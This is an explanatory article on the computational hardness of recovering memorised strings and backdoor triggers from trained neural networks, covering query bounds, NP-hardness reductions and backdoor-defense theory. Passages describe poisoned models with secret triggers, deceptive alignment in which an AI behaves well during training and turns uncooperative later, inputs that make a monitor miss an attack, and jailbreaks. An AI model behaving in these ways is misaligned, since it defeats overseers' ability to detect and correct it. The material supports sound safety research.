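# Is it computationally hard to recover strings that a neural network memorised in ordinary training?

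## What is being asked, and what would count as hard

Recovering memorised strings from a neural network means taking a trained network, without its training data, and writing down the inputs or texts it learned individually rather than through a general rule. For example, a network can learn to give a high score to 16 strings of 64 bits and a low score to the other 18 billion billion. Running the network on every possible string would find the 16, but at a billion strings a second this would take about 585 years. The question is whether a much faster method exists when the network comes from ordinary training and nobody arranged its weights to hide anything. No proof settles this either way. The evidence comes from complexity theory, experiments on small networks, and attempts to extract training text and hidden triggers from language models.

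### Networks, training and memorisation

A neural network is a calculation with adjustable numbers. Its units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and one more number, the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Each layer's results go to the next layer, and the last layer produces the answer, such as a score or probabilities for the next word.

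Training, rather than a person, sets the network's weights. It starts them at small random values, runs the network on a small random batch of examples and measures the error as a single number, the loss. It then uses calculus to find the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. It repeats this with new batches, often many thousands of times. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, "stochastic" because the batches are random. Adam, a popular variant, adapts the step size for each weight using a running record of that weight's recent gradients. Both procedures change the weights only to lower the loss, regardless of whether a person could later read them.

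A network has memorised a string if it does better on that string because the string was in its training data. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates an exact version of this, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023. Train many networks on random subsets of a dataset, then compare those whose subset contained the string x with those whose subset did not:

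$$\operatorname{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[L(A(S),x)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\,[L(A(S'),x)]$$

Here A is the training procedure, S and S′ are the random subsets, and L measures accuracy on x. A large difference means the networks are accurate on x because they trained on it. Someone with only one trained network cannot compute this difference, because that requires retraining, but it defines what they are looking for.

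### Why anyone wants the strings

Much of the interest comes from AI safety, particularly Irving, Bloom and Korbak's *Eliciting bad contexts* (January 2025). They imagine a language-model agent that behaves well in one context but would lie or insert a security hole into code in a related one. The task is to construct that second context, given the model, before anyone encounters it. They call the problem "frustratingly concrete" because the answer is a string that can be checked by running the model on it. They presumed that finding the string would require access to the model's internals, and judged that no approach worked yet.

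One proposed use of this kind of search is in having one AI system monitor another, where it might find inputs that make the monitor overlook an attack. Another is in debates between two models, where it might supply a counterargument that would change the winner but that both models avoid because of their training. The search could be useful even if it took a lot of compute, because developers could run it occasionally and train classifiers that need less compute on what it finds.

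The UK AI Security Institute has since taken up the problem in its *Interpretability* agenda, where it asks whether AI systems contain enough information to construct the contexts in which they might behave maliciously. Irving, Bloom and Korbak allow that the answer could be no, since constructing a whole bad context may be harder for a model than detecting that one exists. For a network that accepts exactly 16 strings, the answer is yes, because the weights determine the set and running the network on every possible input would list it. Memorised strings are a good test case because the only open question is how much computation it takes to recover them.

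The post acknowledges that a search for bad contexts will also find jailbreaks, inputs that produce bad outputs although nobody trained the model to respond to them. A commenter argued that, with enough optimisation of the input, one can get a language model to output almost anything. On the figures he cited, control over the embedding vector at one position (the list of numbers that stands for one token, a word or piece of a word) is enough to dictate about 124 tokens of output half the time. The reply conceded that this was a real problem and asked for a definition that would restrict the inputs. Another commenter suggested keeping only plausible inputs, as judged by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, suggested the same idea in a 2025 call for research proposals, along with the alternative of looking only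 at inputs from real use in which nobody was trying to cause trouble.

Plausibility doesn't reliably show that a string was learned, though, because a fluent sentence can be a jailbreak and a password learned in training can be gibberish. The definition of Zhang and colleagues better separates jailbreaks from learned strings. A jailbreak should work about as well on networks that never trained on it, so its score would be near zero.

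A more basic objection, from another comment, is that a model's bad behaviour probably comes from fresh reasoning about each situation rather than from a stored list of situations in which it would misbehave. If that is right, results on memorised strings apply only to cases where training tied a behaviour to particular inputs.

### Three tasks that go by the same name

The simplest version of the question concerns a membership classifier, a network trained to give a high score to strings in a fixed set and a low score to all others. Given the network, the task is to find the n-bit strings x whose score f(x) is above a threshold. Running the network once checks a candidate. This check is slightly unreliable, because training uses only a tiny fraction of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and the network may also give a high score to a string outside the set. This hardly matters when the network accepts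 only a few strings in total.

A generative model is a different object. It assigns probabilities to the next token, and a memorised string has to come out of it as text. The probability that it writes the continuation y₁, …, y_ℓ after a prompt p is a product with one factor per token:

$$q(y \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(y_t \mid p, y_{<t})$$

A model's probability of producing a passage is the product of its probabilities for each token, so it shrinks quickly with length. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.3, far better than guessing at random from a vocabulary of many thousands, will write out a given 50-token passage about once in 10²⁶ attempts. So a model can have memorised a passage that nobody will ever see it produce. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) reports this for passages from books in the language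 model Llama 3.1 70B. A probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ could count as evidence of memorisation there, because comparable text from outside the training data scored no higher.

Definitions of success also differ in how much help the searcher gets. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) lists several. A text is extractable if someone without the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model write it out exactly. It is k-extractable if the model completes it word for word when given the k tokens that preceded it in training. The second definition assumes the searcher has those k tokens, which someone with only the network does not have.

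Checking is also harder here, because a text that appears in the output may be merely predictable, or the prompt may have led the model to it. Cooper and colleagues used a published procedure that searches for a short prompt to elicit a given sentence, and got Llama 2 13B to output a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The same procedure also elicited a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. The researchers therefore compare each candidate with similar text that the model cannot have trained on. On Wikipedia text, OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token continuations from outside its training data about 24% as often as those from inside it, so counting every match as memorised would overcount badly.

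In the last version of the task, the searcher knows a behaviour and must find its trigger, the input that switches it on. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the standard set-up, in which an attacker replaces a small part of the training data so that the model behaves normally except on a secret trigger, such as a password. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that includes ten such models, and the searcher is told the undesirable behaviour of each. In one model, the word "flower" triggers wrong answers to science questions. In another, the trigger is any system log indicating that an audit is under way. Only the first trigger is a memorised string in the strict sense, because the second is a general condition that many different texts satisfy.

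An input can produce the behaviour without being the trigger. Another task in the same benchmark involved editing a story about a politician's healthcare plan so that the model would expect experts to call the plan "rash" instead of "sound". The search produced a garbled sentence about shingles, fever and headache, which evoked the medical meaning of "rash".

Finding triggers and extracting training text can overlap. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) reports that models with triggers tend to memorise the poisoned training examples, so extracting that text can reveal the trigger.

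In all of these tasks, testing a guess takes much less computation than finding a good one. That makes them search problems, like opening a combination lock. The difference is extreme for a membership classifier, so a method can succeed even if nearly all its guesses are wrong. It can propose a million strings, run the network on each and keep the 16 with the highest scores.

### One neuron that spells out its string

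There is a simple reason to expect the task to be easy. Write each bit as +1 or −1, and let s be the string to store. Take a single neuron whose weights are the entries of s and whose bias is −(n−1):

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(s_1x_1 + \dots + s_nx_n - (n-1)\big)$$

If x equals s, every product is 1, the sum is n and the output is 1. Each bit where x differs from s changes a +1 to a −1 and lowers the sum by 2. The sum for any other string is therefore at most n−2, subtracting n−1 leaves at most −1, and ReLU makes the output zero. With n = 64, the stored string gives 64 − 63 = 1, and any other string gives at most 62 − 63 = −1. Adding the outputs of 16 such neurons gives a perfect membership classifier for 16 strings. Recovering the strings takes no search, because the signs of each neuron's weights are its stored string.

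How hard it is to recover a memorised string depends on what the searcher can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes several levels of access. Black-box access lets the searcher choose inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal values, and white-box access adds the rest of the model's internals, including weights and gradients. Outside-the-box access covers information about how developers built and deployed the system.

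The single neuron returns zero on every string except one, so a searcher with black-box access can do no better than guess. The gradient of the output with respect to the input doesn't help, because it is also zero wherever the ReLU is off. A searcher who can see the total before the ReLU needs only 64 trials, flipping each bit in turn and keeping the flip if the total rises. A searcher who has the weights doesn't need even those trials. The question about trained networks assumes white-box access and no training record, since a person with the training data could look the strings up.

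### Why training need not store strings this way

Such weights exist, but training may not find them. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (2021) points out that training can learn a function only if the architecture can approximate it efficiently, but that it is not obvious to what extent this condition is sufficient.

Many different weights also give identical outputs, and so the same loss. For example, a linear first layer, with no ReLU, could store two strings s and t as the rows s + t and s − t. The first row is zero wherever the strings disagree and the second is zero wherever they agree, so neither row spells out a string. The next layer recovers the total for s as half the sum of the two results, and the total for t as half their difference, so the network computes the same function as if the rows were s and t. With 16 strings, all blended into every neuron, the first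 layer can look like noise. A reader could still undo this blending by multiplying the two layers' weight matrices together, but that generally doesn't work when there is a ReLU between the layers.

Trained networks seem to blend features. Graham and colleagues note that network activations represent more features than they have dimensions, in directions that do not line up with single neurons, which researchers call superposition. Evidence on where networks store memorised examples is mixed. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) cites two image-classification studies of wrongly labelled pictures. Stephenson and colleagues traced the memorisation to the late layers, while Maini and colleagues found it in small sets of neurons dispersed over the whole network. Wrongly labelled pictures are quite different from random bit strings, and a researcher could know which neurons are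 involved without being able to read a string off them.

Random strings also have no meaningful parts that a researcher could use to check a partial recovery. A network that recognises dogs may contain an ear detector, which a researcher can recognise as such, but someone who has read half of a random 64-bit string cannot tell from those bits whether they are correct. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, studying how language models recall facts, treated pure memorisation as a distinct kind of learning problem that constrains which explanations of a network are possible.

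### What "hard" could mean

The claim that recovery is hard can refer to the worst case or the typical case. Recovery is hard in the worst case if every efficient method fails on some network, which may be one whose weights someone deliberately set to hide the strings. NP-hardness results are of this type. Typical-case hardness depends on how often a method succeeds on a network trained in the ordinary way, with the strings, starting weights and batches drawn at random. A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy in the typical case. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) notes that training a network is computationally hard in theory, yet practitioners routinely do it efficiently, using stochastic gradient descent and a few tricks such as making the network larger than necessary. The same might be true of recovery,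 and a worst-case theorem could not rule that out.

Complexity theorists ask how the work grows with the string length n, and they call a method efficient if the work stays below some fixed power of n. An experiment measures the work at only one length. At a billion runs a second, trying every 34-bit input takes 17 seconds, so no 34-bit string is out of reach, however steeply the work grows for longer strings. A method classed as inefficient can even take fewer steps than one classed as efficient. At n = 64, an inefficient method that takes 2^(n/2) steps needs about four billion, while an efficient one that takes n¹⁰ steps needs 2⁶⁰, about 270 million times as many.

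Finally, a problem can be hard for the methods people have tried or hard for every efficient method. Experiments can test the first directly, but the second needs a proof. An unconditional proof seems out of reach. Candidates for a membership classifier can be checked efficiently, so proving that no efficient search exists would also prove P ≠ NP, a major open problem in computer science. The remaining options are to assume that some other problem is hard and reason from there, or to try more methods. Repeated failures are weak evidence of hardness when the methods resemble one another. For example, every search that follows the output's gradient from a random start fails on the single neuron above, even though the string can easily be read from its weights.

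## How far random sampling and output queries can go

Any method for recovering memorised strings has to beat random guessing, and we can work out how many guesses that would take by counting the possible strings. If a network outputs only yes or no, no choice of inputs does better than guessing. If it outputs a graded score, the search can be much easier, depending on how far from a memorised string the score starts to rise.

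### What random guesses find

Suppose k of the N = 2ⁿ possible strings are secrets, and a searcher runs the network on m different random strings. Each secret has an m/N chance of being among them, so the searcher finds km/N secrets on average.

To see how long the first secret takes, put all N strings in random order. The k secrets divide the other N − k strings into k + 1 stretches, counting the one before the first secret and the one after the last. By symmetry all the stretches have the same average length, (N − k)/(k + 1). The first secret comes right after the first stretch, so its average position is

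$$\frac{N-k}{k+1} + 1 = \frac{N+1}{k+1}$$

With 2 secrets among 8 strings, for example, the first turns up after 3 tries on average. With 16 secrets the formula gives these figures:

| String length | Possible strings | Average tries to the first secret | Time at a billion tries a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 bits | 268 million | 15.8 million | 0.016 seconds |
| 34 bits | 17.2 billion | 1.0 billion | 1 second |
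| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 4.6 hours |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 34 years |

Finding all 16 secrets takes much longer. By the same symmetry, the last one has an average position of 16(N + 1)/17, so a searcher must try about 94% of all strings on average.

Experiments usually fix the number of guesses in advance. Trying 2% of the 2²⁸ possible 28-bit strings takes about 5.4 million guesses and finds, on average, 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 of a network's 16 secrets. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%, so a method that finds one secret in one such network may have succeeded by luck. At 64 bits, the same number of guesses has about one chance in 200 billion of finding any secret, so recovering even one is strong evidence that the method exploits something about the network.

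*Low probability estimation*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, gives a billion forward passes (runs of the network) as an example sampling budget. With 16 secrets, a billion guesses find about 0.9 secrets on average if each secret has 34 bits, and less than a billionth of a secret if each has 64 bits.

### Why clever queries don't help when the output is yes or no

Suppose the network outputs "yes" on a secret and "no" on everything else, as the single ReLU neuron effectively does. With one secret, this problem is usually called the needle in the haystack. Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2003) proved in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Randomized Search Heuristics in Black-Box Optimization* that even the best black-box method needs (N + 1)/2 queries on average, the same number as trying all N strings in random order.

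The proof assumes that the secret is equally likely to be any of the N strings. Each failed try rules out one string and leaves the rest equally likely. After m different failures, the next try therefore succeeds with probability 1/(N − m), whichever untried string the searcher picks. The chance of succeeding on the second try is (N − 1)/N × 1/(N − 1) = 1/N, and the same cancellation gives 1/N for every later try. Success is equally likely on each try from 1 to N, so the average number of tries is (N + 1)/2. Repeating a query wastes a try, and random choices don't help either, because a randomised method amounts to picking a fixed plan at random, and no fixed plan has a lower average.

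The argument extends to k secrets. After m failed tries, the next new try succeeds with probability k/(N − m), so the best possible method needs (N + 1)/(k + 1) tries on average to find the first secret. Finding one secret gives no hint about the rest, because they are still equally likely to be anywhere among the untried strings, so no method can find more than km/N secrets on average with m queries.

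This result needs no cryptographic assumption and holds whether or not P equals NP. It bounds what the searcher can learn from queries, so unlimited computing power between queries wouldn't help. It averages over random secrets, so it describes the typical case.

The randomness matters because a searcher who knows that the secret belongs to some smaller set X can try only the members of X. This takes at most (|X| + 1)/2 queries on average, as *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018), a survey of query bounds, explains. For example, 64 bits can encode eight characters of text. If the searcher knows that all eight are lowercase letters, only 26⁸ (about 209 billion) strings remain. At a billion tries a second, the average search takes under two minutes.

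### Why the bound doesn't cover weight-reading

The proof assumes that the searcher learns about the network only by running it. Droste and colleagues note that the haystack problem is trivial for anyone who has a description of the function, because the description must specify the needle. A trained network's weights also specify the strings it memorised, though perhaps in a form that is harder to read.

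Droste and colleagues also give a more practical example, finding the shortest routes from one town to all others. Standard algorithms do this quickly when given a map. But suppose the searcher has no map and can only propose a complete set of routes and learn its total length, which counts as infinite if any route uses an impassable road. If only one set avoids all such roads, every other proposal returns the same infinite length, so the searcher can only guess.

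A problem can also be computationally hard even though it takes few queries. Finding the largest group of people who all know one another is NP-hard, but among 100 people, the searcher can learn which pairs know each other with 4,950 queries, one per pair. The searcher can then work out the largest group without further queries, although this may take exponential time, and propose it as query 4,951.

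The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* shows that reading a network's weights can be more accurate than sampling for a related task, estimating the network's average output. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain layered network of the kind described earlier. The method works from the weights alone, without running the network, and its estimates are more accurate than sampling when the network is wide. The networks had random, untrained weights, and an average doesn't identify any particular input, so the result doesn't show that anyone can recover memorised strings from weights, but it does show that a query bound can't rule out doing so.

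### When the score rises with each correct bit

Most networks output a number, and the number may reveal how close a guess is, as the single neuron's total before the ReLU does. Suppose the secret is 1011 and the score is the number of correct bits. A searcher starts from 0010, which scores 2, and flips each bit in turn:

| Bit flipped | String tried | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1010 | 3 | keep |
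| 2nd | 1110 | 2 | undo |
| 3rd | 1000 | 2 | undo |
| 4th | 1011 | 4 | keep |

This takes five queries, one for the starting string and one for each bit. The same procedure finds any n-bit secret in at most n + 1 queries from any starting string. The bits can contribute different amounts to the score, as long as correcting a bit always raises it. A 64-bit secret takes at most 65 queries, compared with an average of 9 × 10¹⁸ for a single secret when the output is only yes or no.

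Having 16 secrets makes little difference if the score counts matches with the nearest one. Flipping a bit to match the nearest secret always raises the score, so a climb that makes repeated passes over the bits ends at one of the 16. If each secret is equally likely to be the endpoint, collecting all of them takes 54 climbs on average, or only about 16,000 runs even at 300 runs per climb.

If a score adds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on for correct bits, and the searcher knows how much each bit is worth, one query is enough to work out the secret. A score of 13 can only be 8 + 4 + 1, so the bits worth 8, 4 and 1 are correct and the rest are wrong.

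### When the score is flat

Suppose the score is zero unless a string is within r bits of the secret. *The Runtime of Random Local Search on the Generalized Needle Problem* (Doerr and Kelley, 2024) derives the exact average running time of a simple local search on this problem. The search flips one random bit at a time and keeps the change unless the score falls. While the score is zero, no flip can lower it, so the search keeps every change and wanders at random.

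Take a 10-bit secret with r = 1. Eleven of the 1,024 strings give a non-zero score, namely the secret and its ten neighbours. Trying strings in random order reaches one of them after 1,025/12, or about 85, tries on average. From a start with half its bits correct, Doerr and Kelley's formula gives about 155 steps for the local search, which is worse than guessing. With a score that counted correct bits, 11 queries would have found the secret itself. For long strings and small r, the local search takes about

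$$\frac{2^n}{\binom{n}{r}}$$

steps on average, where the denominator is the number of ways to choose r of the n bits. That is almost the same as random sampling.

Even if scores are useful only in a small zone around each secret, that zone is a larger target than the secret itself. At 64 bits, 65 strings lie within one bit of a given secret and 2,081 within two. With 16 well-separated secrets and a billion random guesses a second, finding a secret takes 34 years on average, while reaching a one-bit zone takes about 205 days and a two-bit zone about six days. A searcher limited to a few million runs could not realistically expect to reach any of these targets.

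The reverse case, where scores are useful far from the secret but uninformative close to it, is much easier. Suppose the score counts correct bits but drops to zero within two bits of a 64-bit secret. A search that keeps each bit flip that raises the score will get stuck with three bits wrong. It then has to flip all three at once, but there are only 41,664 ways to choose three bits out of 64.

With better queries, the searcher can find the secret without first querying any string near it. The searcher can stay at a random string with about half its bits correct, flip each bit in turn, note whether the score rises and undo the flip. After 65 queries the searcher knows what every bit should be, and query 66 is the secret. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* also describes a version by Jansen in which distant scores locate only the blank zone, and the secret could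 be anywhere inside it. A two-bit zone contains 2,081 candidates, so once the searcher has found the zone, finding the secret takes about 1,041 queries on average.

Scores may also rise in a direction that has nothing to do with the secret. In what Droste and colleagues call a trap, the score is the number of ones in the string, except that the secret gets a much higher score. Hill-climbing moves toward the string of all ones wherever the secret is, and typical search heuristics do much worse than guessing.

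These examples suggest that hard negatives could matter because training on them lowers the scores of strings a few bits from a secret. If scores further out still slope usefully towards the secret, a searcher may be able to follow that slope or use the bit-by-bit notes. If the slope disappears there too, output queries are little better than guesses. Researchers have to measure which case ordinary training produces, because they can't predict it from the query bounds.

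### Counting the cost fairly

In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC makes outperforming random sampling the goal of its research on understanding network outputs. Applying that standard to string recovery requires a common unit of computation. Counting queries doesn't work for white-box methods, because a searcher with the weights can run or analyse the network without sending queries to anyone. A simple alternative is to convert all the computation into forward passes and estimate how many secrets that many guesses would find.

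A gradient step needs a forward pass and a backward pass, which together take about as much computation as three forward passes. This can save computation, because one gradient estimates the effect of changing every bit, while flipping 64 bits separately takes 64 runs. But a fair comparison counts every step of every restart. If a method makes 200 attempts of 5,000 gradient steps each, it uses the equivalent of about 3 million forward passes, even if only one attempt succeeds. With 16 secrets of 34 bits each, 3 million guesses recover about 0.003 secrets on average, so recovering one would be far above the baseline.

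The baseline should use the same programming shortcuts as the method under test. A hill-climber that flips one bit can update the first layer's totals without recomputing them from scratch. An exhaustive search can do this too, if it orders the strings so that each differs from the previous one in only one bit.

The computation that helper models, such as weight readers, require is harder to account for because most of it happens before anyone runs them on the target network. Someone has to train the helper and usually thousands of example networks with known secrets. Suppose all this takes as much computation as 10¹² forward passes. Trying every 34-bit string takes 1.7 × 10¹⁰ passes, so the helper would have to recover all the secrets from at least 59 networks before it could save any computation. With 64-bit strings, it could save computation on the first network, provided it worked.

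In codebreaking, too, a narrow count can miss much of what an attack requires. *Brute force attacks*, from the engineering association IEEE, describes attacks that move work into a one-time setup by computing tables in advance. *The Full Cost of Cryptanalytic Attacks* analyses a method for computing discrete logarithms, a problem on which some encryption relies. For a group of n elements, the method takes about n^(1/2) processor steps, but what the paper calls its full cost is about n^(2/3). For a group of 2¹²⁸ elements, these figures are roughly 2⁶⁴ and 2⁸⁵.

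A test of recovery also needs a rule to limit false positives, since a method could otherwise "recover" every secret by listing all possible strings. Keeping only the 16 highest-scoring candidates removes most wrong answers, and for a list of 1,024 this takes only 1,024 extra forward passes. But it assumes that the searcher knows there are 16 secrets. Without that number, a searcher who relies on queries alone can't be sure of having found them all without trying every possible string.

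## What complexity theory proves about finding inputs, and what it leaves open for trained networks

Query bounds don't apply to a searcher who can read the weights. Even with the weights, no efficient method can take every ReLU network and target output and find an input that produces that output whenever one exists, unless P = NP. The proof uses networks constructed to make such inputs hard to find, and training may never produce networks like these.

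### Turning a logical formula into a network

The hardness comes from the 3SAT problem. A 3SAT formula has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The task is to decide whether the variables can be set so that every clause is true. 3SAT is NP-hard, so an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check efficiently. Most researchers believe no such method exists.

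In 2017, Katz and colleagues argued that any 3SAT formula can become a ReLU network, so that satisfying the formula and reaching a certain output are the same task. Their proof had flaws, which Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired. An expanded version, Sälzer and Lange's *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), works through a formula with three clauses:

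(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not b or c or d)

Write true as 1 and false as 0. When the inputs are bits, the construction needs only one hidden neuron per clause. Each neuron outputs 1 if its clause is false and 0 if it is true:

| Clause | Neuron | Inputs that make the clause false |
|---|---|---|
| a or b or c | ReLU(1 − a − b − c) | a = b = c = 0 |
| not a or b or not c | ReLU(a + c − b − 1) | a = c = 1 and b = 0 |
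| not b or c or d | ReLU(b − c − d) | b = 1 and c = d = 0 |

In the second row, a = c = 1 and b = 0 gives 1 + 1 − 0 − 1 = 1. Any other values of a, b and c give 0 or less, which ReLU turns into 0. The last layer subtracts the three results from 3, so the network's output is the number of true clauses. The input 0101 gives 3, so it satisfies the formula, while 1010 gives 2 because it makes the second clause false. Ten of the 16 possible inputs give 3.

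A formula with thousands of variables becomes a network in the same way, and writing down the weights takes little time. A method that always finds an input with the maximum output, if one exists, would therefore solve 3SAT.

When inputs can be any real number, the proof needs extra neurons to restrict each one to 0 (false) or 1 (true). The 2017 proof included neurons for this purpose, but they also accepted ½. With every variable set to ½, the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5, which counts as true, so every formula would have appeared satisfiable. Sälzer and Lange's replacement computes |x − ½|. For x between 0 and 1, this is largest only at 0 and 1, so requiring the maximum forces every input to be one of those two values.

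The problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for deeper networks whose weights and biases can take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive). *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard*, a blog post with a similar reduction, notes that the hardness carries over to any model that contains a one-layer ReLU network.

The hard part is working out which ReLUs are on. Once the on-off pattern is fixed, the network is a linear function, and standard methods quickly find a suitable real-valued input or show that there is none. Ten ReLUs have at most 1,024 patterns, few enough to try them all, but 300 ReLUs can have 2³⁰⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

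The theorem is about deciding whether a suitable input exists, but someone looking for memorised strings already knows that one does. In the worst case this knowledge doesn't help. If a method always found a suitable input within a known time when there was one, then running it for that long and checking its answer would show whether a given network has one.

Defending a system can be even harder. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) considers a defender who must choose a modification of limited length so that no prompt makes the system output a given string. This problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP and is larger, most theorists believe. The proof again builds the system around a logical formula.

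### Why this doesn't settle the trained case

In all these proofs, the formula determines the weights, so a method could fail on those networks and still succeed on nearly every trained network. The network with one neuron per memorised string also has a single hidden layer, but anyone can read its strings from its weights, so the same architecture includes both very easy and very hard cases.

Training could conceivably produce a network whose top-scoring input is hard to find. Suppose someone labels random inputs with the number of clauses they satisfy in a Boolean formula, and a network learns to count them. Finding an input with the top score would then mean solving the formula, perhaps when nobody knows a solution. But that input would not be a memorised string, because the network would score it by a general rule. A memorised string was in the training data, so recovering it is a different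 task from solving a problem that nobody has solved.

*Naturally learned behaviors in deep MLPs resist detection*, a study of small membership classifiers, sets conditions that would exclude such cases. Gradient descent must set the weights, and the behaviour must be confined to a few inputs because of how training generalises, not because of the starting weights. The task must also give no reason to expect that an ordinary program would hide the input. For example, a network that responds only when a cryptographic hash of the input (a scrambled summary that is hard to reverse) starts with 100 zeros would not qualify. The study suggests that, under these conditions, one might hope some mechanistic method can find the input easily, even if nobody knows the method yet.

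Under cryptographic assumptions, someone who deliberately designs a network can build in special inputs that nobody else can feasibly find. *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard* therefore separates networks that an adversary has tampered with from those drawn from an ordinary training distribution. It describes detection in the ordinary case as conjectured to be easy, but doesn't give the argument.

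### Recognising a trigger is easier than finding it

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when a defender can recognise a trigger. Their definition is a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function f from some class, such as all networks of a certain size.
2. Chance picks a trigger x\* from that distribution.
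3. The attacker chooses a second function f\* from the class. It must differ from f on x\*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, each half the time, and must say which. The defender also gets the function's full description, including any weights.

A class is defendable if one detection method wins with high probability against every attacker. The random trigger x\* makes this possible. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing x\*, it could start with a function that already behaved oddly there and then remove the oddity. The defender could not tell which function came first.

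With unlimited computing power, the defender's success depends on the VC dimension of the class. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, functions that accept at most 16 strings can label any 16 inputs in every way, but they cannot accept 17 inputs at once, so their VC dimension is 16. For a class with VC dimension d, the best achievable probability of winning is

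$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where Θ hides a constant factor. If f\* differs from f on only one of the 2⁶⁴ strings of 64 bits, and all strings are equally likely, then with d = 16 the product dε is about 10⁻¹⁸.

The defender wins by learning a replacement function. It runs the function it received on random inputs, fits a new function to the results and checks what the new function predicts for the suspect input x\*. It repeats this with new samples and rejects the function it received if most of the predictions for x\* disagree with that function's output. Because f and f\* differ so rarely, about four in five samples of roughly 1/(5ε) inputs contain none on which they differ. The trigger has no effect on a function fitted to such a sample, so that function usually predicts the normal answer for x\*.

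This detection method is efficient if the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that some polynomial-time algorithm can find a good approximation to any function in the class from random labelled examples. But Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient method can detect triggers in the class of all polynomial-size circuits.

The guarantee from learnability doesn't extend to neural networks in general. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, discusses a result that no efficient algorithm can learn even two-layer networks of yes-or-no neurons on arbitrary data, provided it is hard to find approximately shortest vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The monograph stresses that this doesn't make practical networks unlearnable, because real data may be much more favourable.

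Recognising a memorised string, though, is easier than recovering it, so a guarantee of detection does not guarantee recovery. A function that accepts only one string is about as easy to learn as any, because answering "no" is almost always right, and a defender can flag any input the function accepts. But a searcher restricted to yes-or-no queries must still try half of all strings on average to find the accepted one.

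Christiano and colleagues give one example, decision trees, in which both tasks are easy. A decision tree checks one bit at a time and branches until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. A random input reaches a given leaf with probability 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the number of different bits checked along the way. The defender can therefore run the tree once and reject any input that ends at an unusually deep leaf. A searcher can find these rare inputs by listing the deep leaves and reading the required bits along each path. Christiano and colleagues call the depth check mechanistic because it uses the way the function computes its answer instead of testing other inputs.

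Other functions can be harder to inspect. Thomas Read found a Boolean formula that differs from a very simple one on a single input. Searching for a part of the formula that almost never switches on would not reveal this input, because on random inputs every gate receives each possible combination of signals with probability at least 1/8. A logically equivalent version does have such a part, which switches on with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ for n-bit inputs, so the search could work if the whole formula were rewritten first. Checking neurons one at a time could fail in the same way, although Read wrote his formula by hand and training may not produce anything like it.

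### When nobody designs the weights

*Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* explains that ARC studied the game because an AI system might behave well in training so that it could act uncooperatively later. No attacker would insert this behaviour. It would have to arise from the architecture and the training data, and its trigger need not be random. Christiano and colleagues find defences based on learning unsatisfying because a similar learning process would have produced the bad behaviour.

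They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the construction in their impossibility proof. They find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in a looser sense, and note that reverse-engineering networks is still an active research area. They also suggest that access to the whole training process, including the data, may be enough to detect a trigger even if the network is obfuscated.

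Random secrets fit the game better than deceptive alignment does. Experimenters draw the strings at random. Training fills the attacker's role and must produce a network that accepts whichever strings were drawn.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) shows that if training can install a rule from a polynomial number of examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and obtain the rule too. The paper distinguishes obtaining the rule from eliciting a single trigger. The result doesn't help recover random memorised strings, because the examples the defender would need include the strings themselves.

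### SGD can imitate any efficient learning algorithm

A theorem in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) suggests that restricting the question to networks trained by SGD doesn't exclude deliberately hidden strings. Suppose some algorithm can learn a family of functions in polynomial time from a polynomial number of examples. Abbe and Sandon prove that a network of polynomial size can then learn the same family with almost the same accuracy, using SGD on one example at a time.

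However, the network needs special starting weights, rather than small random ones, that make it work like a computer. As the network simulates the algorithm's steps, SGD's updates store information in the weights. The starting weights don't depend on which function the network has to learn. For any fixed power of n, one set of starting weights can work for all learning problems that some algorithm solves within that limit.

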